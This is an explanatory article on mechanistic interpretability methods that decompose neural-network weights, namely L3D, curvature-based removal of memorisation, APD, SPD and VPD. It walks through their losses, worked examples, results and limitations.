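The researchers compared the method with PCA on small transformers trained to compute x + y modulo 113. Such networks are known to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the directions can be checked against a known algorithm. Across five networks, about 14 directions in the middle layer of the PCA graphs appeared irrelevant to the output, compared with three for the new basis. The new basis also needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. Its directions were more likely than PCA's to contain a single frequency in only one network. Clustering only sometimes separated the frequencies into modules.

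Results were better on five small MLPs trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of every network. In the network examined most closely, keeping only 25 connections between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction per layer separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction alone ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, close to the whole model's 94.6%. Setting it to the average value for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction for this distinction. However, these networks were only slightly better than a linear classifier, so the test was easy.

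The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others made little sense. PCA gave similar results. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a large increase. The new basis was more consistently sparse in a model with a million weights, but they found no evidence of modules in either language model.

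They suspect that the method failed because, like SVD, it allows no more features than dimensions.

### Directions that reconstruct gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, drops this limit and works with directions in parameter space. The method, L3D, starts by comparing a network's output on one input with its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes how the difference between the two outputs would change with each weight. (Comparing an output with itself would be useless, because the gradient of the behavioural loss is zero at the original weights.)

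L3D learns a matrix V_in that converts each gradient into a score for every candidate direction, and a matrix V_out that contains the directions. It keeps the largest 10% of scores in a batch, multiplies each by its direction, and adjusts both matrices to make the sum match the original gradient. It restricts each direction to low rank in each of the network's weight matrices, which makes the search computationally feasible and favours simple parts.

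| Network | Directions learned | Relative error in the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Ten inputs, mixed through five hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of an 8-million-weight story model | 100 | 40% |
| One convolutional block of MobileNetV3-small | 100 | 23% |

In the three toy networks, each direction matched the computation for one input feature, even where those computations shared weights. The researchers had set the number of directions to the number of features. In another test with six groups of inputs, they allowed eight directions, and L3D left two unused. The error for squares arises partly because the 10% setting allows an average of only half a direction per input.

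For the squares, moving the weights along a single direction mainly changed the matching output, although large enough steps began to affect other outputs.

The results for real models are preliminary. In the story model, one direction was most active where "you" follows "Thank", and another where "a" follows "Once upon". Chrisman and colleagues chose their main examples by hand, but they also list the rest and consider most of them interpretable. However, these directions leave 40% of the gradient unexplained, so they miss much of what the block does. In the image model, 40% of the directions were never active.

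### Curvature and memorisation

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) used curvature to separate memorised text from more general abilities. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example rises sharply when the weights move in certain directions. But these directions differ between examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a memorised passage and zero on 999 others, while the direction for a shared mechanism has a curvature of 1 on all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 1, so the memorised direction is flatter across the dataset.

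They estimated average curvature with an approximation called K-FAC. For each MLP matrix W, it averages aaᵀ over the activations a that enter W, and ggᵀ over the gradients g at its output. An eigenvector v of the first average and an eigenvector u of the second give a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, whose estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. W is an exact sum of these pieces, each multiplied by uᵀWv. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for activations and 3 and 1 for gradients, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, and keeping 60% of the total leaves only the first piece.

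They applied this to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The table shows how often the model completed memorised text word for word. Given a list of passages to forget, "BalancedSubnet" learns which individual weights to delete. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
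|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature pieces deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Both decompositions generalised to quotations much better than BalancedSubnet. At this size, curvature had a negligible advantage over plain SVD. The advantage was clearer in the 1-billion-weight model, which reproduced 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. Neither edit needs a list of passages to forget, although Merullo and colleagues did use memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

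Editing by curvature also worked better than the SVD edit in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. After low-curvature pieces were deleted, the classifier gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label to 66.5% of them, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The edit to the language model affected some abilities much more than others. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions where the prompt contained the answer. It kept 74 to 86% on questions where it had to recall the facts itself, and 66 to 74% in mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning exactly but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or calculated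 them using narrowly specialised directions. Recall of rarely mentioned facts declined most, and accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

### Local estimates and other data

A full Hessian is too large to compute for most networks. For the transformer with 28 million weights, it would have about 8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC needs about 10 million numbers for a 768-by-3,072 matrix, but only because it treats activations and gradients as independent and ignores interactions between layers. The derivation behind the local interaction basis makes similar assumptions. Even so, the gradient step for GPT-2 small took about 24 GPU-hours on 512,000 tokens.

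K-FAC's independence assumption makes its curvature estimates misleading when separate mechanisms handle separate inputs. Suppose half of all inputs have a = g = (1, 0) and the other half have a = g = (0, 1). Then only the two diagonal weights of W matter, and each has an average curvature of ½. K-FAC gives all four weights a curvature of ¼, so its estimates don't distinguish the two mechanisms from the two unused weights.

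Methods based on gradients or curvature also describe only the immediate surroundings of the trained weights. In the example with two weights, the direction (1, −1) appeared to leave the loss unchanged, but moving along it led to a loss of 1. Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that local gradients work as well as they do. They suspect that large networks have more weights than they need, which makes the loss landscape around them unusually smooth, and they warn that a different training method might not produce this smoothness.

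A direction that is flat on one dataset may not be flat on another. For example, disconnecting h₂ changes the output on any input where h₁ and h₂ differ, even if it seems harmless on a sample where they are always equal. Weight decay offers some protection by discouraging weights that the training data don't need, but it doesn't help with directions that are rarely used. The results on memorisation show that directions with low average curvature can hold facts, quotations and perhaps arithmetic, so discarding them as noise would remove working parts of the network. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the same group's next step, looks for directions that are flat on some inputs but not on others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes how APD finds those inputs without requiring anyone to specify which ones to compare.

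## Attribution-based parameter decomposition

In early 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD splits a whole network's weights into parameter components. For each input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, then trains the few most influential ones to reproduce that output without the rest.

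### Why look in parameter space

Training changes a network by moving its weight vector, θ, in small steps, so Braun and colleagues consider it natural to look for mechanisms in the same space. They also list what any space of mechanisms should allow:

- Mechanisms should lie between doing nothing and doing everything the network does. In parameter space, the zero vector does nothing and θ does everything. A vector could count as in between if it is shorter than θ and has a positive cosine similarity with it.
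- A mechanism may involve many neurons, several attention heads or more than one layer. A vector in parameter space has an entry for every weight, so it can cover all of these.
- A network may compute more functions than it has neurons. The vectors for these functions can share weights.
- Some mechanisms may work on several dimensions at once. Language models seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, and a circle needs two dimensions.

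Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in parameter space implements a fact, such as that the sky is blue, even if the network stores that fact in neurons spread across several layers.

Several components can contribute to the same weight, and their contributions sum to its value. If a weight equals 2, one component may contribute 5 and another −3. Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview with one of the method's inventors, found this strange at first. But SVD does the same thing, and a method that doesn't favour the weight axes has to allow it. The masks that Csordás and colleagues learned can only keep or delete individual weights, so they can't separate two mechanisms that share a weight.

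### The shortest description

Under the minimum description length principle, the best description of some data is the shortest one. Braun and colleagues apply this principle to the mechanisms that a network uses on each input. Suppose there are C components, and recording how strongly one affects the output takes α bits. Recording all C strengths takes Cα bits. If most are zero, listing only the active components takes fewer bits. Each entry in the list needs log₂C bits for the component's index and α bits for its strength. With C = 1,024 and α = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of three active components takes 3 × (10 + 8) = 54.

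This calculation assumes that every component is a single rank-one matrix. A component of higher rank needs α bits for each rank, but still only one index. The cost of describing an input x is therefore

L(x) = Σ (log₂C + α r_c), summed over the active components c,

where r_c is the total rank of the component's matrices. Reducing the first part of the cost means using few components on each input, which Braun and colleagues call minimality. Reducing the second part means using components of low rank, which they call simplicity.

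There is a trade-off between the two parts. With the numbers above, describing two active rank-one pieces takes 36 bits if they are separate components and 26 bits if they are merged into one rank-two component. But the merged component also takes 26 bits when the network uses only one of the pieces, which would take 18 bits as a separate component. Merging therefore lowers the average number of bits only if the network uses both pieces on more than 8/18, or about 44%, of the inputs on which it uses either.

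A larger α raises this threshold. At α = 0, all components merge into one, which is the original network. As α grows without limit, every component becomes rank one. So α controls how finely the method divides the network, and researchers have to choose its value. Filan suggested that the description-length principle should be able to determine such choices. Sharkey answered that one must first fix other quantities, such as the acceptable error, and that he expects a range of trade-offs rather than a single optimum.

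The third requirement, faithfulness, is that the components sum to θ. This doesn't follow from counting bits. Braun and colleagues add it so that the decomposition describes this particular network rather than another with the same behaviour.

The penalty also depends on the inputs. Filan gave the example of a car's steering wheel and speedometer. They do different jobs, but both operate whenever someone drives, so a single component for both would incur a smaller penalty than two. Separating them takes unusual inputs, such as a test of the speedometer alone in a garage. Sharkey agreed. He also accepted that APD might leave a network undivided if every input uses all of its mechanisms, which he thought possible for small networks trained on modular addition.

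### One training step

Ideally, components would count as inactive on an input only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, left the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues show why a weaker test isn't enough. A decomposition could consist of a set of expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but unrelated to how the original works, plus a last component equal to θ minus the sum of the experts. These components sum to θ, and on any task a single expert gives the right output, yet the decomposition reveals nothing about the original.

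With 100 components, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to remove some and keep the others, so testing them all is out of the question. APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter. Each training step has five parts:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and compute the gradient of every output with respect to every weight.
2. Use these gradients to calculate an attribution for each component on each input.
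3. Keep the components with the largest attributions, allowing an average of k per input.
4. For each input, add up the components kept for it and run the network again with only those weights.
5. Compare the two outputs, compute the losses, and adjust the components to reduce them.

For a network with d outputs f₁ to f_d, the attribution of component P_c on input x is

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o/∂θ_i) P_c,i )² ],

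where i runs over all the weights and o over the outputs. The inner sum estimates how much removing the component would change output o, ignoring the sign. The rest of the formula takes the root mean square over all outputs.

Suppose a network has weights θ = (2, 3) and outputs 2x₁ and 3x₂. On the input (1, 0), the gradient of the first output is (1, 0) and the gradient of the second is (0, 0). If the components are (2, 0) and (0, 3), their attributions are √(½ × 2²) ≈ 1.41 and 0. With k = 1, APD keeps (2, 0) and gets the correct output, 2. Two components that both equal (1, 1.5) also sum to θ, but each has an attribution of about 0.71, and keeping only one gives an output of 1. Training then changes the kept component to reduce this error. In practice, two components rarely have exactly equal attributions. As Sharkey told Filan, APD trains the slightly stronger one, whose attribution on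 similar inputs should then grow.

APD ranks attributions across the whole batch, so one input can use more components than another, and k does not have to be a whole number. With 2,048 inputs and k = 1.28, APD selects the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch.

The gradients take a lot of compute because they need one backward pass per output. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 50,000 backward passes for each prediction. Braun and colleagues suggest that a random estimate might reduce this to one.

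### What the losses prevent

APD minimises a weighted sum of three losses, L_faithfulness + βL_minimality + αL_simplicity.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components, Σ_i (θ_i − Σ_c P_c,i)². Without it, the best solution would be any simple networks that gave the right outputs, even if the original network computed them differently.

The minimality loss is a distance, such as the mean squared error, between the network's outputs with parameters θ and with parameters κ, written D(f(x | θ), f(x | κ)). Here κ is the sum of the components that APD kept for the input x. Without this loss, APD could split θ into C components, each equal to θ/C. These would sum to θ exactly, and each would be small enough to have a low simplicity loss, but none would do a separate job.

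The simplicity loss penalizes high rank in the active components. Without it, one component could equal θ and all the others could be zero. The components would still sum to θ and reproduce the network's outputs exactly, and every input would use just one component.

Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly, because a singular value of 0.001 adds as much to the rank as a singular value of 5. APD instead uses the Schatten-p penalty, Σ|λ|^p, which raises the singular values λ of every matrix in every active component to a power p, usually slightly below 1, and adds up the results. With p = 0.9, singular values of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 1.87, while singular values of 1 and 1 give 2, so the penalty favours the matrix of lower rank. To avoid computing an SVD of every component at every step, Braun and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of outer products and replace each singular value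 with the product of the two vectors' lengths.

The second run removes all the inactive components at once, so none of these losses tests whether one can remove only some of them. The attributions give some protection against the trick with expert networks, since two components that cancel each other, such as P and −P, have equal attributions and are both candidates for the top k. But this protection depends on the accuracy of the gradient estimates.

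For some networks, Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to match certain hidden activations of the first, because APD might otherwise reach the right outputs by a different computation. They didn't want an exact match everywhere, since theories of computation in superposition predict that unused mechanisms cause interference inside the network, and a run without those mechanisms shouldn't have that interference. How closely the activations should match remains an open problem.

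### Sensitivity to k

The hardest setting to choose is k, the average number of active components. One of the test networks computed 100 functions of 100 inputs, each nonzero 1% of the time, so one function was in use on average. Setting k = 1 would match this average, but the number of functions in use varies by chance, and nearly half of all batches would need more active components than k = 1 allows. In those batches, APD can reduce its error by putting two functions into one component.

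Braun and colleagues therefore used k = 1.28, which was enough for almost every batch. Most batches could then activate more components than they needed, and APD used the extra ones by spreading some functions over several components. With k = 1, fewer functions were spread out, but more components contained two functions. Both problems nearly disappeared when the researchers restricted each component to rank one in each layer of a similar network, which suggests that allowing higher-rank components was partly responsible.

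Sharkey told Filan that they chose k for the toy networks by adjusting it until the known mechanisms appeared. This isn't possible for a language model, whose mechanisms aren't known in advance. A wrong k can also produce a result that looks reasonable. APD split one matrix in a toy network into about 100 parts, and Braun and colleagues accepted this as correct. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, three of them later concluded that the matrix was a single mechanism and blamed a poor choice of k for the split.

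The loss coefficients mattered even more than k. The coefficient of the simplicity loss ranged from 0.7 to 20 across the experiments. Learning rates and batch sizes mattered less. The method was most fragile in the smallest network, where five features shared two dimensions, and Braun and colleagues hoped that larger networks would be easier. They also tried penalising attributions directly, which would remove the need for k, but early attempts worked less well for reasons they didn't understand.

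The method also requires choosing the total number of components. Some components "die" in training (stop being active on any input), so the researchers started with more than they needed. For 100 functions, they used 130 components in a one-layer network and 200 in a two-layer one. Sharkey expected the necessary surplus to be closer to a factor of two than a factor of 100.

### Shrinkage, gradients and layers

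Even when APD found the right directions, its components were too short, averaging 89% and 94% of the correct length in the two superposition networks. Braun and colleagues suspect this happens because the minimality and simplicity losses conflict. Unlike rank, the Schatten penalty falls when a component shrinks. With p = 0.9, making a component 10% shorter lowers its penalty by about 9%. Since the components still summed to the original weights, the missing part of each mechanism had to be in other components, so shrinkage also mixes mechanisms slightly.

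A more basic weakness is that APD estimates the effect of removing a component from gradients, which only measure the effect of a tiny change. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two earlier tokens, and one component gives the first token a score of 10 while the second token's score is 0. The first token gets 99.995% of the attention. A small change to its score has almost no effect, so the gradient estimate is that removing the component would lower the token's share by only 0.05 percentage points. Its share would actually fall to 50%, so APD could easily drop this component as unimportant when it has a large effect.

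Braun and colleagues expected to need better estimates. They suggested integrated gradients, or learning a separate mask for the components on each input.

The definition of simplicity also favours mechanisms that sit in one layer. A mechanism in a single matrix can have a total rank of 1, but the same computation spread over two layers has a total rank of at least 2. APD can still find mechanisms that span layers, but the penalty discourages them. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores how a network arranges its computation in layers, and they speculate that a version of the learning coefficient might work.

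### Memory

Every component in APD is a full vector in parameter space, so it can take as much memory as the network itself. The small transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed has 67 million weights, including its embedding and unembedding matrices. At four bytes per weight, the model takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte. Splitting it into 10,000 full components would require 670 billion numbers, or about 2.7 terabytes. Adam, the optimiser that Braun and colleagues used, also needs a gradient and two running averages for each number, which would bring the total to almost 11 terabytes.

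The number of mechanisms may also grow with the size of the network, in the worst case in proportion to the number of weights, N. The resources APD needs would then grow as N². Braun and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because mechanisms that don't interfere with one another should mostly have low rank or occupy few layers, and such components take much less memory to store. They also argue that APD might need fewer resources than training sparse autoencoders for every layer and working out how their features connect. They couldn't test this because they had run APD only on toy networks.

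Later methods need much less memory because they store only rank-one pieces, but decomposing the parameters of large models still takes vast amounts of computation, according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*.

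## Decomposition by random and adversarial ablation

In June 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which proposed SPD as a successor to APD. SPD uses much less memory, doesn't require a value for k and doesn't estimate the effects of ablation from gradients. It splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, shrinks some of them at random and checks whether the network's output changes. When the researchers tried SPD on language models, they found faults that hadn't appeared in toy networks. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published VPD, which also searches for the most damaging combination of ablations.

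### Cheaper pieces

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and learns the write vectors u and read vectors v by gradient descent. Researchers choose the number of subcomponents in advance and can set it higher than the rank of the matrix, so the method can handle superposition.

A 768-by-3,072 matrix contains 2.36 million weights, but storing one of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers (768 for one vector and 3,072 for the other). VPD decomposed the 28 million weights of the small transformer into 38,912 subcomponents, which take about 121 million numbers to store. The same number of full-sized APD components would take 1.1 trillion.

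In exchange for this saving, a mechanism that spans several layers or needs more than one dimension is now split into several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

### Causal importance

SPD replaces APD's top-k selection with a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent on each input. We can multiply each subcomponent by any factor from its g to 1, and the network's output must stay approximately the same for every combination of these factors. If g = 0, we can shrink the subcomponent by any amount or remove it. If g = 0.95, we can shrink it by up to 5%, and if g = 1, we must leave it unchanged.

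These factors are called masks. The mask for a subcomponent is

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1, and the masked matrix is the sum of the pieces m·uvᵀ. If r is uniformly random, m is uniformly random between g and 1.

There are infinitely many combinations of masks, so no one can measure g exactly. SPD trains a tiny network for each subcomponent to predict g from only the dot product of the subcomponent's read vector with the incoming activation. The network has one hidden layer, with 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and its output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. SPD's masks change with every input, whereas the weight masks that Csordás and colleagues learned were fixed for a whole subtask.

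A subcomponent can have high causal importance even if the output doesn't depend on it. Suppose either of two subcomponents, A and B, is enough to produce a network's output. Giving A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0 satisfies the definition, because every permitted combination includes A. But deleting only A from the original network would leave the output unchanged, because B would remain. Swapping the two values is equally valid, so the definition doesn't always determine a unique set of importances.

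### A training step in SPD

For each batch of inputs, SPD does the following:

1. It runs the original network and records the outputs and the activations entering each matrix.
2. It predicts the causal importance of every subcomponent on every input.
3. It draws a random mask for every subcomponent and runs the network with all the matrices masked.
4. It runs the network again with only one matrix masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
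5. It computes the losses and adjusts the subcomponents and the importance networks to reduce them.

The total loss is

L_faithfulness + β₁L_random + β₂L_layerwise + β₃Σ|g|^p.

The faithfulness loss works as in APD. L_random and L_layerwise measure how much the masked outputs from steps 3 and 4 differ from the original outputs. For language models, the usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. The last term penalises importance. Without it, SPD could set every g to 1, which would fix every mask at 1, so no component would be ablated.

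The exponent p in SPD's importance penalty can be greater than 1, which would be a problem in a sparse autoencoder. With p = 2, splitting a coefficient of 1 into two coefficients of ½ would lower an autoencoder's penalty from 1 to ½, so training would favour using more features. But if SPD splits a necessary subcomponent into two halves, both are still necessary, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to about 2.

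This penalty also avoids the shrinkage found in APD, because it doesn't depend on the length of a subcomponent. Almost every subcomponent receives a gradient at every step, even if its predicted importance is wrongly zero, whereas APD trained only the components it had selected. Researchers still have to choose β₃, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes the results as much less sensitive to β₃ than to k.

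To keep gradients from vanishing, the original version of SPD allowed the importance used in the masks to fall slightly below zero. With a high β₃, SPD split some mechanisms into too many subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this excess splitting largely disappeared when they prevented negative masks.

### Why every combination matters

Suppose a network's output on some input is 5, and two of its subcomponents contribute +3 and −3. As with the components P and −P, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only the +3 gives 2, and deleting only the −3 gives 8. With independent random masks between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is 1.5. SPD can reduce this error by raising the importance of both subcomponents, or by changing them so that they no longer cancel.

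Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table, an extreme version of the trick with expert networks. Each training input has its own component, which produces the correct output by itself and has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. As with the experts, one last component makes up the difference from the original weights, and its importance is always 0. The table only memorises the training outputs, so it can't predict what the network would do with a new input.

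For example, a lookup table for the one-weight network y = 2x with three training inputs has one component equal to 2 for each input and a remainder of −4, which add up to the weight of 2. Each input's own component gives the right answer, 2x. If we also keep another input's component, the output becomes 4x, and if we keep the remainder along with the input's own component, it becomes −2x. The lookup table therefore fails when we test these other combinations, while a single component equal to 2, used on every input, passes.

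Bushnaq and colleagues report that, in practice, it is trivial to get almost perfect outputs by training with the predicted importances themselves as the masks. A good score under those masks is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition trained this way is faithful.

The stricter rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents is enough for one input, and another set is enough for a second. If unimportant subcomponents are harmless in any combination, the two sets together should work on both inputs. One could then build up from explanations of single sentences to an explanation of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually to explanations of larger parts of the model.

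### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks can miss serious errors that occur only under rare combinations of mask values. Suppose 200 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and half add 0.1 to an output while the other half subtract 0.1. With random masks, most of these contributions cancel, and the typical error is about 0.4. A mask that keeps every positive contribution and removes every negative one gives an error of 10. Random sampling would almost never come close to this combination, but gradients identify it directly because they show whether raising each mask value would raise or lower the output.

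VPD adds a loss for such cases. It uses gradient ascent to adjust the values of r so that the output error increases, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. Because the masks still follow m = g + (1 − g)r, this search cannot lower a subcomponent's mask below its predicted importance, g. Ordinary training then reduces the error under these masks, either by changing the subcomponents or by raising their importances.

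Running a new search for every batch would take a lot of compute, so during training VPD carries its values of r over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. The search might then get stuck on masks that no longer do much damage. For evaluation, the researchers therefore start a new search on each batch and give it more steps.

VPD keeps the random masks too, and gives the two output losses equal weight. Random masks help prevent training from stalling early and from improving the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones. VPD also masks a random selection of the 24 matrices at each token position. This covers the case where only one matrix is masked, so VPD doesn't need SPD's extra run for every matrix.

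In a control run without the adversarial loss, the decomposition did much worse when r was small, meaning the ablations were close to the maximum allowed. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the post announcing the method, reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which subcomponents a prediction needed. It suggests that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random ablations or delete as much as they can. The doubt is reasonable because a single set of deletions can easily mislead, but it doesn't show that any particular subnetwork is wrong.

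### The remainder and the importance network

In SPD, training pushes the subcomponents to sum to the original weights, but a small difference can remain. VPD treats this difference as an extra piece for each matrix:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …).

With Δ included, the sum is always exact. Unlike the other pieces, Δ can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation. VPD prevents this by fixing Δ's importance at 0, which allows the random and adversarial masks to remove any fraction of it. If Δ contains something the network needs, removing it raises the output losses. A further penalty keeps Δ's entries small.

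VPD also replaces SPD's many tiny importance networks with a single transformer. A subcomponent's own activation may not be enough to predict its importance, because a later layer might not use its output. The transformer takes in the activations entering all 24 matrices, at earlier and later token positions, and predicts the importance of all 38,912 subcomponents. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as in the matrices it helps to decompose.

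In a sparse autoencoder, such a powerful encoder would raise the question of whether the original network represents the features the encoder finds. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that any predictor is acceptable in principle, because it only has to predict which pieces one can ablate. But this defence depends on how thoroughly the masks test those predictions. A large predictor could also learn which entry of a lookup table each input needs, and only the ablations would expose the mistake.

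### Penalising frequent use

A rank-one piece can still combine unrelated mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms have the matrices uaᵀ and ubᵀ, so they read different directions but write to the same one. Their sum, u(a + b)ᵀ, also has rank one. If the network never uses both on the same token, merging them leaves the importance penalty unchanged, because the merged piece is important whenever either mechanism is in use. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some decompositions, where certain subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether their activation was strongly positive or strongly negative.

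VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. If that number is n and the importances are all 0 or 1, the penalty is n·log₂(1 + n), before averaging over the batch. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One merged piece, important on 200 tokens | 200 | about 1,530 |
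| Two separate pieces, each important on 100 tokens | 200 | about 1,332 |
| One mechanism cut in half, with both halves important on 200 tokens | 400 | about 3,060 |

Separating the two mechanisms saves about 198, or roughly one unit per token. The last row shows that the penalty doesn't reward splitting a mechanism when the network needs all the parts at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by considering how precisely one would have to store each subcomponent. A rounding error in a subcomponent the network uses on 200 tokens affects 200 predictions, so that subcomponent needs more bits than a rarely used one to keep the total error low. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses the subcomponent. But they chose the formula largely by trial and error, and they are not confident that it is the best one.

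VPD's complete loss has five terms. The coefficients are those used for the small transformer.

| Loss term | Used in SPD? | Coefficient in VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Yes | 10⁷ |
| Output error under random masks | Yes | 0.5 |
| Output error under adversarial masks | No | 0.5 |
| Importance penalty | Yes | 0.0002 |
| Frequency penalty | No | 0.0001 |

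The importance coefficient is one of the settings that need the most care. If it is too high, the subcomponents no longer reproduce the output, and if it is too low, too many are active at once. The learning rates for the subcomponents and for the adversarial search also need tuning. The number of subcomponents matters less, though training seems to work best when it is no more than about twice the number the network needs.

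*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests some checks that don't require knowing the network's mechanisms. The unmasked subcomponents should perform as well as the original network, and at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. Another check is to insert an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the network and see whether the method finds it as a single high-rank mechanism.

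### Grouping subcomponents

The toy networks in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* had known mechanisms, so it was obvious which subcomponents belonged together. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an explicit procedure for other cases, based on the same description-length principle as APD. For k groups, the total cost is

Σ sᵢ(log₂k + αrᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as important if any of its members has an importance above 0.01. As in APD, a larger α favours smaller groups.

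The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually picks one of the few merges that give the lowest objective value, with some randomness so that an early choice doesn't lead to a poor final grouping. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging began to raise the objective value.

For two equally common subcomponents, merging lowers the cost if

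α < [c/(1 − c)] × (log₂k)/2,

where c is the fraction of one subcomponent's active tokens on which the other is also active. With 10,000 groups and α = 8, the two must be active together more than about 55% of the time.

This procedure counts subcomponents as active together only when they are important at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms that connect different positions. In an induction head, for example, a query subcomponent may be important at the current token and a key subcomponent at an earlier one. The procedure might never count these two as active together, even though they would belong to the same mechanism.

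Grouping after training also makes the ablation tests stricter than they need to be. Suppose the pieces that contribute +3 and −3 belong to a single mechanism. If they shared one mask, their contributions would always cancel, and the mechanism could count as unimportant on that input. VPD masks them separately, so both must count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice, but suggest grouping the subcomponents during training if it does. They did not tune α carefully, and rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

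### How much robustness to demand

The example with 200 small contributions also shows why complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, unused circuits can each add a little interference. Normally the interference mostly cancels, and a short description of the computation would leave these circuits out. An unrestricted search could cause a large error by keeping all the positive interference and deleting all the negative. To withstand this, a decomposition would have to classify the unused circuits as important, which would rule out the short description.

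Bushnaq and colleagues respond by using the same values of r for each subcomponent across all the texts in an evaluation batch. Interference varies from one text to another, so a set of masks that exploits it on one text should do little harm on the rest. A systematic fault in the decomposition would affect many texts, so the shared search could still find it.

They also suggest deciding how much robustness is enough by considering which ablations someone might actually make. For example, an engineer might delete subcomponents that a model uses only for biology and want its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same. These deletions would be very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text, and even if they did, they would probably affect only that text.

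This is a sensible standard for editing, but it makes faithfulness depend on the intended use, since a decomposition may be robust enough for one set of edits but not for another. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully satisfactory answer, and that their decomposition of the small transformer, which fails under long adversarial searches, is less robust than they would like.

### Simplicity and gradual importance

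Even complete robustness to ablation wouldn't guarantee that the pieces are easy to understand. The goal is a short description of the computation, but rank and frequency directly measure only how compactly one can describe the weights used on an input. A rank-one piece may write to thousands of neurons, where the nonlinearity combines its contribution with those of other pieces in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues say that finding a general measure of computational simplicity remains an open problem. The importance penalty also favours mechanisms within a single layer, a bias that SPD shares with APD.

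VPD's importance values are mostly close to 0 or 1, even though a subcomponent's influence can vary gradually. This is partly because VPD lowers the exponent p in its importance penalty from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty for an importance of 0.1 rises from 0.01 to about 0.4, while the penalty for a fully important subcomponent stays at 1. Small values are therefore penalized more heavily relative to the ablation they prevent. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training a function that predicts the level of detail at which each subcomponent starts to matter. One decomposition could then provide a short, approximate description or a longer, more accurate one.

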